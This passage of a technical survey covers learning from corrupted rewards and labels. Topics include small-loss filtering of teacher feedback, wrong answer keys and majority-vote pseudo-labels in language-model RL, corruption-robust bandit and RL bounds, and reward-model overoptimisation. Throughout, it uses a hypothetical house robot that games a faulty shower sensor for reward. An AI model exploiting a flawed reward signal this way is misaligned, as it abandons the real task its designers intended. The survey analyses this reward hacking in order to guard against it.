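Two separate agents, each with its own experience, would do only slightly better. If one has never entered the shower, its network may predict 0 there and reject the other agent's readings. But it could reject correct readings from a newly discovered good state for the same reason. Once that agent has also spent time in the shower, the two agree.

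### Filtering human feedback

Small-loss selection has had some success with agents that learn from a teacher's judgements. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, studied agents that receive no numerical reward, only a teacher's marks of good or bad on some of their actions. An existing algorithm, Deep COACH, uses these marks as advantages. CANDERE-COACH adds a classifier that predicts the mark from the state and the action. In each batch, it keeps the marks with the smallest loss and reverses some of those with the largest. Because each mark is either good or bad, reversing a wrong one corrects it. The agent and the classifier both train on the kept and reversed marks.

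The method assumes that every feedback label is equally likely to be wrong, that the practitioner knows the error rate, and that a small set of correct labels is available to start training the classifier. In three simple simulated tasks, with programs rather than people as teachers and 30% or 40% of labels reversed at random, it beat unfiltered Deep COACH. In the hardest task, landing a spacecraft, its average score with 40% of labels reversed was below the level that counts as success.

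With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH learned to balance a pole even when 40% of the marks were wrong. This fits the earlier result that random errors usually preserve the ranking of policies. In such a case, the filter mainly helps the agent learn faster from fewer marks.

In these experiments, when the classifier stayed fixed after its initial training, the share of correct marks among those it kept fell as the policy changed and the agent reached new states. Updating the classifier on the marks it had selected raised that share to about 95% when 30% of the marks were wrong. When 40% were wrong, the share fell and then fluctuated despite the updates.

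Other agents learn from comparisons. The teacher watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. If the model gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the teacher prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)).

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extended co-teaching to three reward models arranged in a circle, each passing the 60% of comparisons with the smallest loss to the next. On a simulated hammering task with 40% of comparisons reversed, about 80% of the selected comparisons were correct, which means about 30% of the reversed ones still got through. The exchange worked better than letting each model select its own data.

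The agent also gets one to three expert demonstrations, and with them it succeeded in over 80% of attempts on three robot-arm tasks at a 40% error rate. On the easiest task, pressing a button, the success rate with the three reward models was about 40% without a demonstration and about 90% with one. Much of the success therefore depended on data that did not come from the unreliable teacher.

The main tests of both methods reversed judgements at random. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, examined errors that depend on the clips being compared. They tested RIME, which filters out judgements that are implausible under its reward model and reverses some of them. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, with 30% of judgements wrong, RIME's average return was 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the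 comparisons where the reward model's predictions were least certain. At 40%, the returns were 309 and 2. But on Walker, another simulated robot, random errors did more harm at 30%, with a return of 363 compared with 498 for the other kind. The results varied widely across five runs.

They also report that methods without a filter often beat RIME, which was not the best of four methods in 94% of the HalfCheetah settings, 63% of the Walker settings and 56% of the settings for a four-legged robot. But four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure counts against RIME.

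Errors that depend on the clips can also do less harm than random ones. When a small vision-language model acted as the teacher for the pole-balancing task, 46% of its preferences were wrong, but the agent scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of preferences was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where a wrong preference does little harm.

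A teacher who always preferred clips of the robot in the shower would be more dangerous than one who made random mistakes, because all three reward models in TREND could learn that rule early and would then discard the few correct comparisons that contradicted it.

### Wrong answer keys in RLVR

Yang and colleagues tested small-loss selection on language models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each, and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the reference answers. They call a wrong reference answer active if the model sometimes writes it and inactive if it never does. For active labels they used wrong answers the model had generated itself, and for inactive labels they used strings it was unlikely to write.

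Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training still raised the average to 36.2% with 90% inactive wrong labels, but lowered it to 21.7% with 90% active ones.

With 50% active wrong labels, ordinary GRPO reached 35.5%. Selecting problems at random gave 34.8%, but selecting them by small loss gave only 18.1%. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, small-loss selection lowered the average from 49.1% to 22.9%.

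Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss means something different here, because every advantage, and therefore the loss, is zero when all eight responses to a problem get the same reward. This happens when the model always answers correctly, but also when the answer key is wrong and the model never gives the key's answer. Small-loss selection therefore favours problems with inactive wrong labels, along with other problems from which the model learns nothing. This explains a lack of progress, but not why the score fell below the untrained model's.

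They did find an early phase that resembles the one co-teaching relies on. With half the labels wrong, the model's most common answer at first became correct more often on both clean and mislabelled problems. The mislabelled problems fell behind only later. Their explanation is that all problems share the same network, so learning to solve a clean problem also helps with similar mislabelled ones.

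This pattern does not always hold. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of reference answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most combinations of model and subject did almost as well as with correct answers. But a Llama model's training reward on mathematics rose at nearly the same rate whatever share of the answers was wrong, which means it was fitting wrong answers about as fast as right ones.

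### The critical share of wrong labels

Yang and colleagues also derived a threshold for active wrong labels. For a mislabelled problem, let L be the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer divided by the probability of the wrong label. On average, training changes L in proportion to

Δ = γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

Here ρ is the share of wrong labels, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled problems. The coupling γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor, measures how much an update on a clean problem helps with a mislabelled one. The first term is the help from clean problems, and the second is the pull of the wrong label. They balance at

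ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

The correct answer gains on the wrong one below this share, and the wrong answer takes over above it. If G_c and G_n are equal, ρ_c is 50% for γ = 1, 33% for γ = 0.5 and 9% for γ = 0.1.

The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label and that each problem gets enough responses. It also treats γ, G_c and G_n as constant, although they change as the model learns, so it is more convincing about early training than about the eventual collapse it predicts above ρ_c.

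The formula doesn't account for the possibility that learning one wrong label makes a model more likely to learn others. For example, if an answer key rounds every result down when it should round up, a model that learns this mistake on one problem is more likely to repeat it on the next. Systematic errors like this should lower the threshold.

A second version adds a KL penalty and implies that the model tolerates less noise if its starting point favours the correct answer. This is doubtful, because the penalty has no effect at the start of training and would later tend to keep the model near that favourable starting point.

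### Online Label Refinement

Instead of discarding suspicious problems, Yang and colleagues replace their labels. Their method, Online Label Refinement, first trains on the original labels for a few epochs. In every epoch it records the most common answer to each problem and the share of the eight responses that gave it. After that, it replaces a label with the current majority answer if two criteria hold:

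- The majority's share has been rising, with a fitted slope of more than 0.05 per epoch.
- The current majority answer is also the one that has won most often so far.

Suppose the answer key lists 21, but the correct answer is 12. In five successive epochs, 12 is the most common answer, appearing in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 of the eight responses. Its share rises by about 0.09 per epoch on average, so the method replaces 21 with 12.

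| share of wrong labels | inactive, GRPO | inactive, refined | active, GRPO | active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement gained an average of 3.6 points across the six mathematics benchmarks with inactive wrong labels and 3.9 with active ones. On the three other benchmarks, it gained 3.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. At 50% active wrong labels, more than 90% of the majority answers that met both criteria were correct, and dropping either criterion lowered that accuracy by about 20 points.

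The size of the gains is less certain than it appears from the averages. With active wrong labels, the refined score is higher at 50% noise than at 30%, probably by chance. At 50% noise, the score was 41.9% with a slope threshold of 0.05, but 36.8% with 0.075 and 35.4% with 0.025, the last no better than ordinary GRPO. A larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, gained only 1.2 points in mathematics with active wrong labels and 0.3 with inactive ones.

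An active wrong label can also meet both criteria. If training on the key's 21 makes the model answer 21 increasingly often, 21 becomes a steady majority with a rising share, and refinement keeps the wrong label. The experiment may have made this less likely because it drew active wrong labels from the model's current answers. A problem's wrong label could therefore change from one epoch to the next, whereas a misprint in an answer key stays the same.

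### When the majority answer is wrong

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the answer key with the model's own majority answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this answer can be wrong. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or a small sample happens to favour a less likely one.

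More responses fix only the second problem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability 0.6. A majority of five responses is wrong 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong only 2% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, these error rates rise to 68% and 98%. The learner generally cannot tell from the model's answers which case applies, because a wrong majority looks the same as a correct one. Like the mirror-image environments of Everitt and colleagues, the two cases differ only in something the learner never observes.

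*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with the difficulty of the benchmark, so they are most common where help would be most useful. It also describes a self-reinforcing loop in which rewarding a wrong majority gives it more votes in the next round. Zhu and Kang measured a similar pattern.

GRPO makes weak majorities especially influential. If a share f of the responses gives the winning answer, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f). That is 1.73 for an answer with two votes out of eight, but only 0.38 for one with seven. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding the majority only if it has enough votes and a clear lead. This guards against accidental majorities, but a wrong answer that the model gives consistently is still rewarded.

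Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL training. Across three models and two benchmarks, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the 0.7% excludes problems that a model already solved sometimes and then solved more often.

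The damage varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the losses did not show in the average. On the problems where the model ended up worse or had always failed, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none of those in the last third of training.

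As the wrong answers took over, the majorities also stopped changing. A stable majority, the second criterion in Online Label Refinement, can therefore mean that the model has settled on a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues treat frequent changes in the majority as a warning and weaken or skip updates on problems at risk. On the Llama model, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

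Online Label Refinement has an advantage over TTRL because it starts from labels that are partly correct. In Yang and colleagues' comparison at 50% noise, TTRL scored 36.9%, while refinement reached 41.9% with active wrong labels and 44.9% with inactive ones. The correct labels add information that the model's own answers lack, which can turn some wrong majorities into right ones. But if the labels contain the same mistake that the model makes on a whole type of problem, the majority vote matches the wrong labels and refinement leaves them in place.

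## Guarantees for a limited amount of corrupted data

Correction, estimation and sample selection all assume something about the pattern of the errors, for example that they are random or that correct readings outnumber wrong ones. Robust statistics limits only how much of the data is altered, and allows an adversary to choose which records to alter and how. This approach gives strong guarantees on fixed data. The guarantees for agents are weaker, and they become useless if one sensor stays broken for the whole run.

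### Estimating an average from contaminated data

In the ε-contamination model, an adversary inspects a dataset and replaces up to a fraction ε of the records with arbitrary values. The learner receives only the resulting dataset. In the simplest task, each record is a list of d numbers, and the goal is to estimate the mean of the uncontaminated distribution.

A single false record can ruin an ordinary average. In a dataset of a thousand records, one false value of a million shifts the average by 1,000. When each record is a single number, the median is much safer. If the data follow a normal distribution and an adversary replaces a random 1% of them with huge numbers, the median moves by only 0.013 standard deviations. Taking a separate median for each of many coordinates works less well, because the same 1% of records can have huge values in every coordinate. With 10,000 coordinates, the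 small shifts add up to a distance of about 1.3 standard deviations from the true mean.

Better estimators have an error bound that does not grow with the dimension d. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) credits two groups with the first efficient ones, both from 2016. For normally distributed data, the estimator by Diakonikolas and colleagues has an error of at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 1%, that expression is 0.021 for any d, although a larger d requires more data.

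A small share of corrupted records cannot shift the mean far without noticeably increasing the variance. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a share ε of the records must lie about δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance there. For example, if 1% of the records shift the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, they must lie about ten standard deviations away, and they double the variance. An algorithm can therefore look for a direction with too much variance, remove the most extreme records and repeat. Any corrupted records that remain add too little variance to be detected, so they can shift the mean only slightly.

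### Learning a policy from a contaminated dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from existing records and cannot collect more. Each record contains a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when an adversary may replace a share ε of these records. It proves that for every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learned policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order dHε. This shortfall grows with H, the number of steps in an episode, and with the dimension d, the number of features that describe a state and action. With a plain table of S states and A actions, d is S × A.

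The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. Among 1,000 state-action pairs, at least one accounts for no more than 0.1% of the records, so the adversary makes all its changes to that pair's records. Suppose the dataset has a million records and the adversary may alter 500 of them (0.05%). The rarest pair has at most 1,000 records, so the adversary can change its average reward by 0.5.

Suppose another pair has a true average reward of 0.5, while the rarest pair has an average of 0.75 in the data. If nobody has altered the data, the rarest pair is better by 0.25. But its true average could also be 0.25, if the adversary turned 500 zeros into ones. The data look the same in both cases, so whichever pair the algorithm chooses, it loses 0.25 per step in one of them. Over 100 steps the loss is 25, which equals dHε/2.

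Zhang and colleagues contrast this with robust statistics. In mean estimation, every record carries information about all d coordinates. In a table of rewards, each record carries information about only one pair, so the algorithm has to solve d = S × A separate estimation problems. An adversary who concentrates on one pair can raise the contamination there from ε to dε. Once ε reaches 1/d, the adversary can replace all the records of the rarest pair, and no useful guarantee is left. For example, if there are 1,000 equally common pairs and all the records of one are corrupted, ε is 0.1%, which equals 1/d.

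### How coverage limits the damage

Zhang and colleagues also built an algorithm that comes close to the lower bound when the data cover everything well. It works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it uses robust regression, a relative of robust mean estimation, to predict the reward plus the value of the next state, and then picks the action with the highest prediction. With unlimited data, its remaining loss is of order

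(σ + H)H²ε/ξ

where σ is the standard deviation of the random noise in rewards and ξ measures coverage. In a table, ξ is the share of the data that belongs to the rarest pair. It can be at most 1/d, and in that best case the loss is of order dH³ε if σ is no larger than H. This matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H². The algorithm does not need to know ε, but the guarantee is empty unless ε is smaller than ξ.

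Real datasets often leave out many state-action pairs. For such data, Zhang and colleagues added pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from the value of pairs that rarely appear in the data. When values are stored in a table, the penalty is roughly H√(ε/ν), where ν is the pair's share of the data. If ε is 0.0001, the penalty is 0.1H for a pair with 1% of the data and H, as much as an episode's entire reward, for a pair with 0.01%.

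The resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy with a small coverage ratio, which is the largest factor by which a policy visits some pair more often than it appears in the data. The loss grows with the square root of the coverage ratio times ε, so the guarantee is weaker than the one for full coverage. It can still help against a fixed fault. If the house robot's shower makes up 0.1% of a dataset and ε is set to 0.1%, the penalty cancels the shower's false reward. This protection depends on the shower staying rare in the data, and an agent that collects its own data can make it more common.

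Pessimism also requires a known ε. Zhang and colleagues proved that without full coverage, no algorithm can both learn the best policy from clean data and tolerate contamination of unknown size. Suppose 1% of the records concern action 1 and all show a reward of 1, while action 2 averages 0.5. The records for action 1 may be accurate, or action 1 may always give a reward of 0 and an adversary may have altered them all. An algorithm that succeeds on clean data has to choose action 1, so in the contaminated case it averages 0.5 less reward per decision than it would with action 2.

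### Contamination while the agent collects data

An agent that can still act can try action 1 in half of all rounds. An adversary that controls 1% of the rounds can then shift that action's average by at most 0.02. This is why Zhang and colleagues expected online learning, where the agent collects its own data, to be easier.

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* gives a smaller lower bound for an adversary that watches each action and its result, and may then replace the reward and the next state in up to a share ε of the episodes. With probability at least 1/4, the learned policy is worse than the best one by at least ε/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. Since 1/(1 − γ) acts as the episode length H, the bound is of order Hε and does not depend on d. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the loss is at least 0.5 out of a possible 100. The argument again uses two environments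 that no policy can handle equally well, and an adversary that makes one look like the other.

No algorithm at the time matched this bound without extra help. Zhang and colleagues showed that an existing method, natural policy gradient, finds a policy with a loss of order √ε if corrupted rewards are bounded. A version that filters outliers achieves a loss of order ε^(1/4) even when they are unbounded. At ε = 1%, these expressions are 0.1 and 0.32, compared with 0.01 for the lower bound. The guarantee for natural policy gradient also relies on a second policy that already explores the environment well.

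Later work shows that the dimension matters online too, at least if the adversary sees the action before it intervenes. Suppose there are ten actions and 100,000 rounds, and the adversary may alter 1,000 rewards. Nine actions give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, the tenth does so with probability 0.6, and all other rewards are 0. The adversary can make the best action look like the rest by changing some of its ones to zeros, which takes about one alteration per ten tries. If the agent divides its rounds equally, it tries each action 10,000 times, so 1,000 alterations are enough for the whole run. The agent can then only guess, and misses the best action nine times out of ten. Dividing the rounds unequally doesn't help, because some action then gets fewer than 10,000 tries, and it could be the best one. The adversary has hidden a difference of 0.1, which is d times ε (10 × 0.01).

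Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, credit Bogunovic and colleagues with the general result that regret is at least of order dC, where C is the total alteration over the run. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) uses a similar construction for tasks with several steps. The adversary intervenes only when the agent picks the best of d actions in a particular state, which lets it cause regret over the first dC/2 visits to that state.

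Di and Gu also proved that order dC is achievable, apart from logarithmic factors and the regret without corruption. They studied the linear bandit, where each round is a single decision and rewards are linear in d features. Earlier work had shown this for rewards with a fixed average, and Di and Gu extended it to rewards that an opponent changes from round to round. Their algorithm requires C in advance, and the version for infinitely many actions is too slow in high dimensions. But the order Hε is too low for an adversary that acts second, since the loss is d times larger even when H is 1.

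### How a few false rewards can hide the better arm

A bound on regret over a whole run has to allow for altered rewards at the worst possible time. Researchers have studied this mostly in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, and each arm pays a random reward with a fixed average. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the corruption budget. In each of the T rounds, the adversary may change the rewards of all arms, and the largest of these changes counts towards the budget:

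C = Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

Here a stands for an arm. The adversary knows the probability that the agent will draw each arm but must make its changes before the agent draws one.

An efficient agent does not try a bad arm for long, so it bases a decision about the whole run on a small part of it. If the average rewards of two arms differ by Δ, the agent tries the worse one about log(T)/Δ² times over T rounds. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, that is about 1,400 times, or 0.14% of the run. This formula leaves out constants, and the proof by Lykouris and colleagues allows for about 71,000 tries, or 7% of the run, if the permitted chance of failure is 1%.

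An adversary can exploit this against active arm elimination, a standard algorithm. The algorithm tries all arms in turn and keeps a margin of error for each average. It permanently drops an arm once that arm's average falls below another's by more than the two margins combined. With the settings above, the margin after n tries is √(19.8/n). Suppose the arms pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and the adversary turns every 1 from the better arm into a 0. The averages are then 0 and about 0.5, so the algorithm drops the better arm after 317 tries of each. The adversary has altered about 190 rewards, but the agent loses 0.1 in every remaining round, so its regret is nearly 100,000.

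This attack works because the algorithm never revises its choice. Lykouris and colleagues used a different construction to prove a limit for every algorithm whose regret on clean rewards grows only like log(T)/Δ. Such an algorithm tries the worse of two arms so rarely that there must be a long period, from some round C to round 3C, in which it tries that arm only a handful of times. The adversary makes the better arm look worse for the first C rounds and then stops. The agent hardly tries the better arm until round 3C, so it doesn't detect the change. It loses Δ in true reward in most of the first 3C rounds, for a regret of about 3ΔC. C is a power of T in this proof, so the proof does not imply that 190 or 1,400 false rewards would ruin every efficient algorithm.

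No algorithm can avoid regret of order C in the worst case. If one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an adversary can make them look identical for the first C rounds. The agent can then only guess which arm is better, and for at least one of the two possible answers its expected regret is at least C/2.

### Algorithms that recover from early corruption

If the agent knows C, it can simply add C/n to its margins, because altered rewards can shift an average over n tries by at most that much. It then keeps the better arm, since it drops an arm only once the evidence outweighs all possible corruption. The wider margins make the agent more cautious even when no rewards have been altered.

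For an unknown C, Lykouris and colleagues run many copies of arm elimination in parallel. In each round, the agent picks copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and lets it choose the arm. High-numbered copies learn slowly but receive few corrupted rewards. If the adversary alters 190 rewards, the eighth copy, which acts in one round out of 256 on average, receives an average of 0.74 of them. When a slow copy drops an arm, all faster copies must drop it too. If this leaves a fast copy with no arms because it had wrongly dropped the best one, the agent uses an arm that a slower copy still considers.

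This works, but the slow copy takes a long time to correct the fast ones. If it needs to try each of two arms 1,400 times and gets one turn every 256 rounds, the correction takes about 720,000 rounds. The regret bound reflects this delay, since it multiplies C by the number of arms and by 1/Δ.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the earlier multiplicative dependence on corruption with an additive one. Their regret bound is roughly the regret without corruption plus a term of order KC, where K is the number of arms and C is the total corruption. The algorithm divides the run into periods of increasing length and never drops an arm. In each period, it tries an arm less often the worse that arm looked in the previous period. It ignores all older data, so early corruption loses its influence. The agent also chooses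 at random, so the adversary can't target only the rounds in which a rarely tried arm comes up. In a period of N rounds, alterations totalling C′ shift any arm's average by at most about 2C′/N beyond ordinary chance error.

In the example, KC is 380, compared with a regret near 100,000. But this comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is, because the bound leaves out large constants. With the constants that Gupta and colleagues specify and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm would try both arms equally often throughout a million rounds. The result describes how regret grows in very long runs.

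It also leaves a gap between the upper bound of order KC and the lower bound of order C. Gupta and colleagues closed this gap in special cases, such as when the agent knows C or the average reward of the best arm. Zimmert and Seldin later made the bound on average regret depend less on the number of arms when there is a single best arm.

### Corrupted episodes with many states

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the budget to tasks with several steps, where the adversary may change both rewards and transitions. Here C counts corrupted episodes. Dropping bad actions and choosing randomly among the rest works for bandits but fails in these tasks, because the agent first has to reach the states it needs to learn about. If reaching a goal takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, random choices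 reach it in about one episode in a million. The paper therefore combines elimination of bad actions with optimism, the usual strategy of favouring actions that might still turn out well.

Chen, Du and Jamieson removed the product of C and √T from the bound in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but kept a term in C². When the number of corrupted episodes is known, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* (2021) reduced this term to C times the number of states and actions, and gave a corresponding lower bound. Wei, Dann and Zimmert achieved a bound that grows linearly in C without needing to know C in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method runs several algorithms, each assuming a different C, and uses the results to work out which assumptions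 are too low.

The table omits constants, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps. The last column uses one million episodes and C = 1,000. Rewards are scaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so the regret cannot exceed 1,000,000.

| source | is C known? | growth of regret | example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | no | (1 + C)√T + C² | 2,001,000 |
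| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* | no | √T + C² | 1,001,000 |
| *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* | yes | √T + C | 2,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | no | √T + C | 2,000 |

The first two bounds are already useless when 0.1% of the episodes are corrupt. The last two remain useful as long as C is a small fraction of T, although the factors the table leaves out can be large. In Wei, Dann and Zimmert's tabular algorithm, C is multiplied by S × A.

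### Why one broken state uses up the budget

All these bounds become useless for the house robot. Treat each round as a choice between cleaning, with an average true reward of 0.6, and standing in the shower, where the true reward is 0 and the sensor always reads 1. The largest difference between observed and true reward is at least 1 in every round, whichever option the robot picks, and it cannot be more than 1. The sum is therefore

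C = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = T

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can have a regret above T. Once C equals T, a bound of order C, KC or √T + C allows at least that much, so every agent satisfies it. The robot can spend the entire run in the shower, at a regret of 0.6T, and still satisfy all three bounds. The same happens with many states, because Wei, Dann and Zimmert measure the corruption of an episode by the largest change to any state and action, so one permanently broken state corrupts every episode even if the other 999 work perfectly.

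Di and Gu instead count only changes to rewards that the agent receives, so a robot that visits the shower n times has C = n. This does not help either. The robot loses 0.6n in true reward through these visits, and a bound of order dC allows a loss of order dn, so the bound does not limit the number of visits. Their algorithm also needs an upper limit on C before the run starts, and the only safe limit is T.

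The size of the fault does matter. If a sensor reads 0.05 too high in one state, C grows by only 0.05 per round. With two arms, a regret of order KC then means an average loss of about 0.1 per round, apart from constants. This guarantee is still useful, although the loss does not shrink however long the agent learns. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that an agent can lose about η per round when an adversary corrupts each round with probability η.

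A budget also does not distinguish random from systematic errors. If a sensor flips 10% of all readings at random, C is at least about 0.1T, and the bounds allow a permanent loss. But random flips at that rate do not change the ranking of the arms, so an ordinary algorithm eventually finds the best one. The bounds are too pessimistic here because they have to hold for the worst adversary with the same budget.

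Exp3, a bandit algorithm for rewards that an opponent controls completely, has regret of order √T at any level of corruption, but only when regret is measured in observed rewards. By this measure, a robot that stays in the shower has no regret, because no other choice would have given it higher readings. Gupta and colleagues argue that for problems such as click fraud, where false clicks are worth nothing, regret should count only uncorrupted rewards. They show that no algorithm can keep its regret by that measure at order √T for every level of corruption.

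*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) proposes limiting where corruption can occur instead of how much there is, because a large change in a single state makes the usual bounds grow in proportion to the number of episodes. An opponent may change the transitions at Λ fixed steps of every episode, as often and as strongly as it likes, while the other steps follow fixed probabilities. Regret then grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, but exponentially in Λ. With 100 states, ten actions and one vulnerable step, the bound becomes informative after about a million episodes. With two consecutive vulnerable steps, it takes about a billion.

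This handles the kind of fault Schlisselberg and colleagues have in mind, such as a router that fails at the same point in every transmission. It does not handle a false reward, because they measure regret in the environment as the opponent has altered it, using the losses the agent observes, and under this measure the robot in the shower again has no regret.

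## Optimising a reward model that is accurate on average

Methods for handling wrong labels work best on a fixed dataset, so a natural plan is to apply them to one. Designers collect rewards or human judgements, clean them, and train a reward model to predict the reward of any state or response. They then train a policy to score highly under that model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, follows this plan, using people's comparisons of responses as the data.

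The first stage is ordinary supervised learning, so the guarantees for fixed data apply, but they limit only the reward model's average error on that data. The second stage searches for policies that the model scores highly, and it may find ones whose scores are wrong.

### The coverage ratio

Let r̂(s) now stand for the reward model's score in state s, and let e(s) = |r̂(s) − r(s)| be its error there. For a language model, s is a prompt together with a response. If D(s) is the share of the dataset that comes from s, the average error on the data is

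err(D) = Σ D(s) e(s)

A policy π that spends a share d_π(s) of its steps in s meets a different average error:

err(π) = Σ d_π(s) e(s) = Σ [d_π(s) / D(s)] × D(s) e(s) ≤ κ × err(D)

Here κ is the coverage ratio, the largest value of d_π(s)/D(s). It is 1 for a classifier whose new cases come from the same distribution as its training data, but it can be arbitrarily large for a policy. If the policy reaches a state that is missing from the data, the inequality gives no bound.

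The two sides of the inequality are equal in the example of the house robot's shower. If 1% of the dataset comes from the shower, and the reward model is wrong only there, with an error of 1, then its average error on the dataset is 0.01. A policy that spends all its time in the shower has a coverage ratio of 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is the average error under that policy. Testing the model on held-out data may not reveal even the 0.01, because the held-out rewards come from the same broken sensor.

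The reward model's errors under two policies matter for regret. If training picks the policy π̂ with the highest score, its true reward per step falls short of that of the best policy, π*, by at most err(π̂) + err(π*). The first term accounts for overrating π̂ and the second for underrating π*, so the data must cover both policies.

The largest ratio can be pessimistic, because a policy may hardly ever visit the state where it occurs. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a version that replaces the maximum with an average. The policy's error is at most √(average of (d_π/D)²) × √(average of e²), with both averages taken over the training data. In the shower example this gives 10 × 0.1 = 1 again. But if a policy spends 0.1% of its time in a state that makes up a millionth of the data, and otherwise matches the data, κ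 is 1,000 while the first square root is only about 1.4.

The ratio also depends on how designers use the reward model. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. No response can become more than n times as likely as before, so κ is at most n if the training data came from the same language model. With n = 16 and an average error of 0.01, the error after selection is at most 0.16. Quantilisation, which picks at random from a top-scoring share of a trusted policy's actions, has a similar cap. Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Making each of 100 words in a response twice as likely makes the whole response 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely.

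This may help explain a finding in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model performed in best-of-n sampling. In RLHF, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

### Low test error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., ICML 2025) studies when a low test error guarantees a good policy. It rescales regret to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. It then fixes a limit on the test error, measured against the true reward as a fraction of its range, and a limit L on the regret. A data distribution is safe if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret below L, and unsafe otherwise.

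Their first theorem is reassuring. If the data give every state-action pair some positive probability, then for any L above 0 there is a test error low enough to make the distribution safe. A sufficient condition is

test error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × D_min × L

where D_min is the share of the data that belongs to the rarest pair. The coverage inequality leads to the same formula with 2 in place of √2, because no policy can have a coverage ratio above 1/D_min. Fluri and colleagues show that their version is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

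The condition is very hard to meet in practice. The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so the right-hand side is at most D_min × L/√2. With a million state-action pairs, D_min is at most one in a million. Keeping regret below 0.1 then requires a test error below 0.00000007.

The second result instead fixes the test error first. The data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits together make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted test error. To prove this, take a reward model that is correct everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. Its test error is within the limit because the pairs are rare, and the bad policy is optimal under it. With a permitted error of 2%, a shower that supplies 1% of the data meets this condition.

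For some tasks, a permitted error of 1% is too high whatever data the designers collect. This is true if at least 100 policies have high regret and no two of them ever visit the same state-action pair. The pigeonhole argument behind the dHε bound then implies that the pairs visited by at least one of these policies make up no more than 1% of any dataset.

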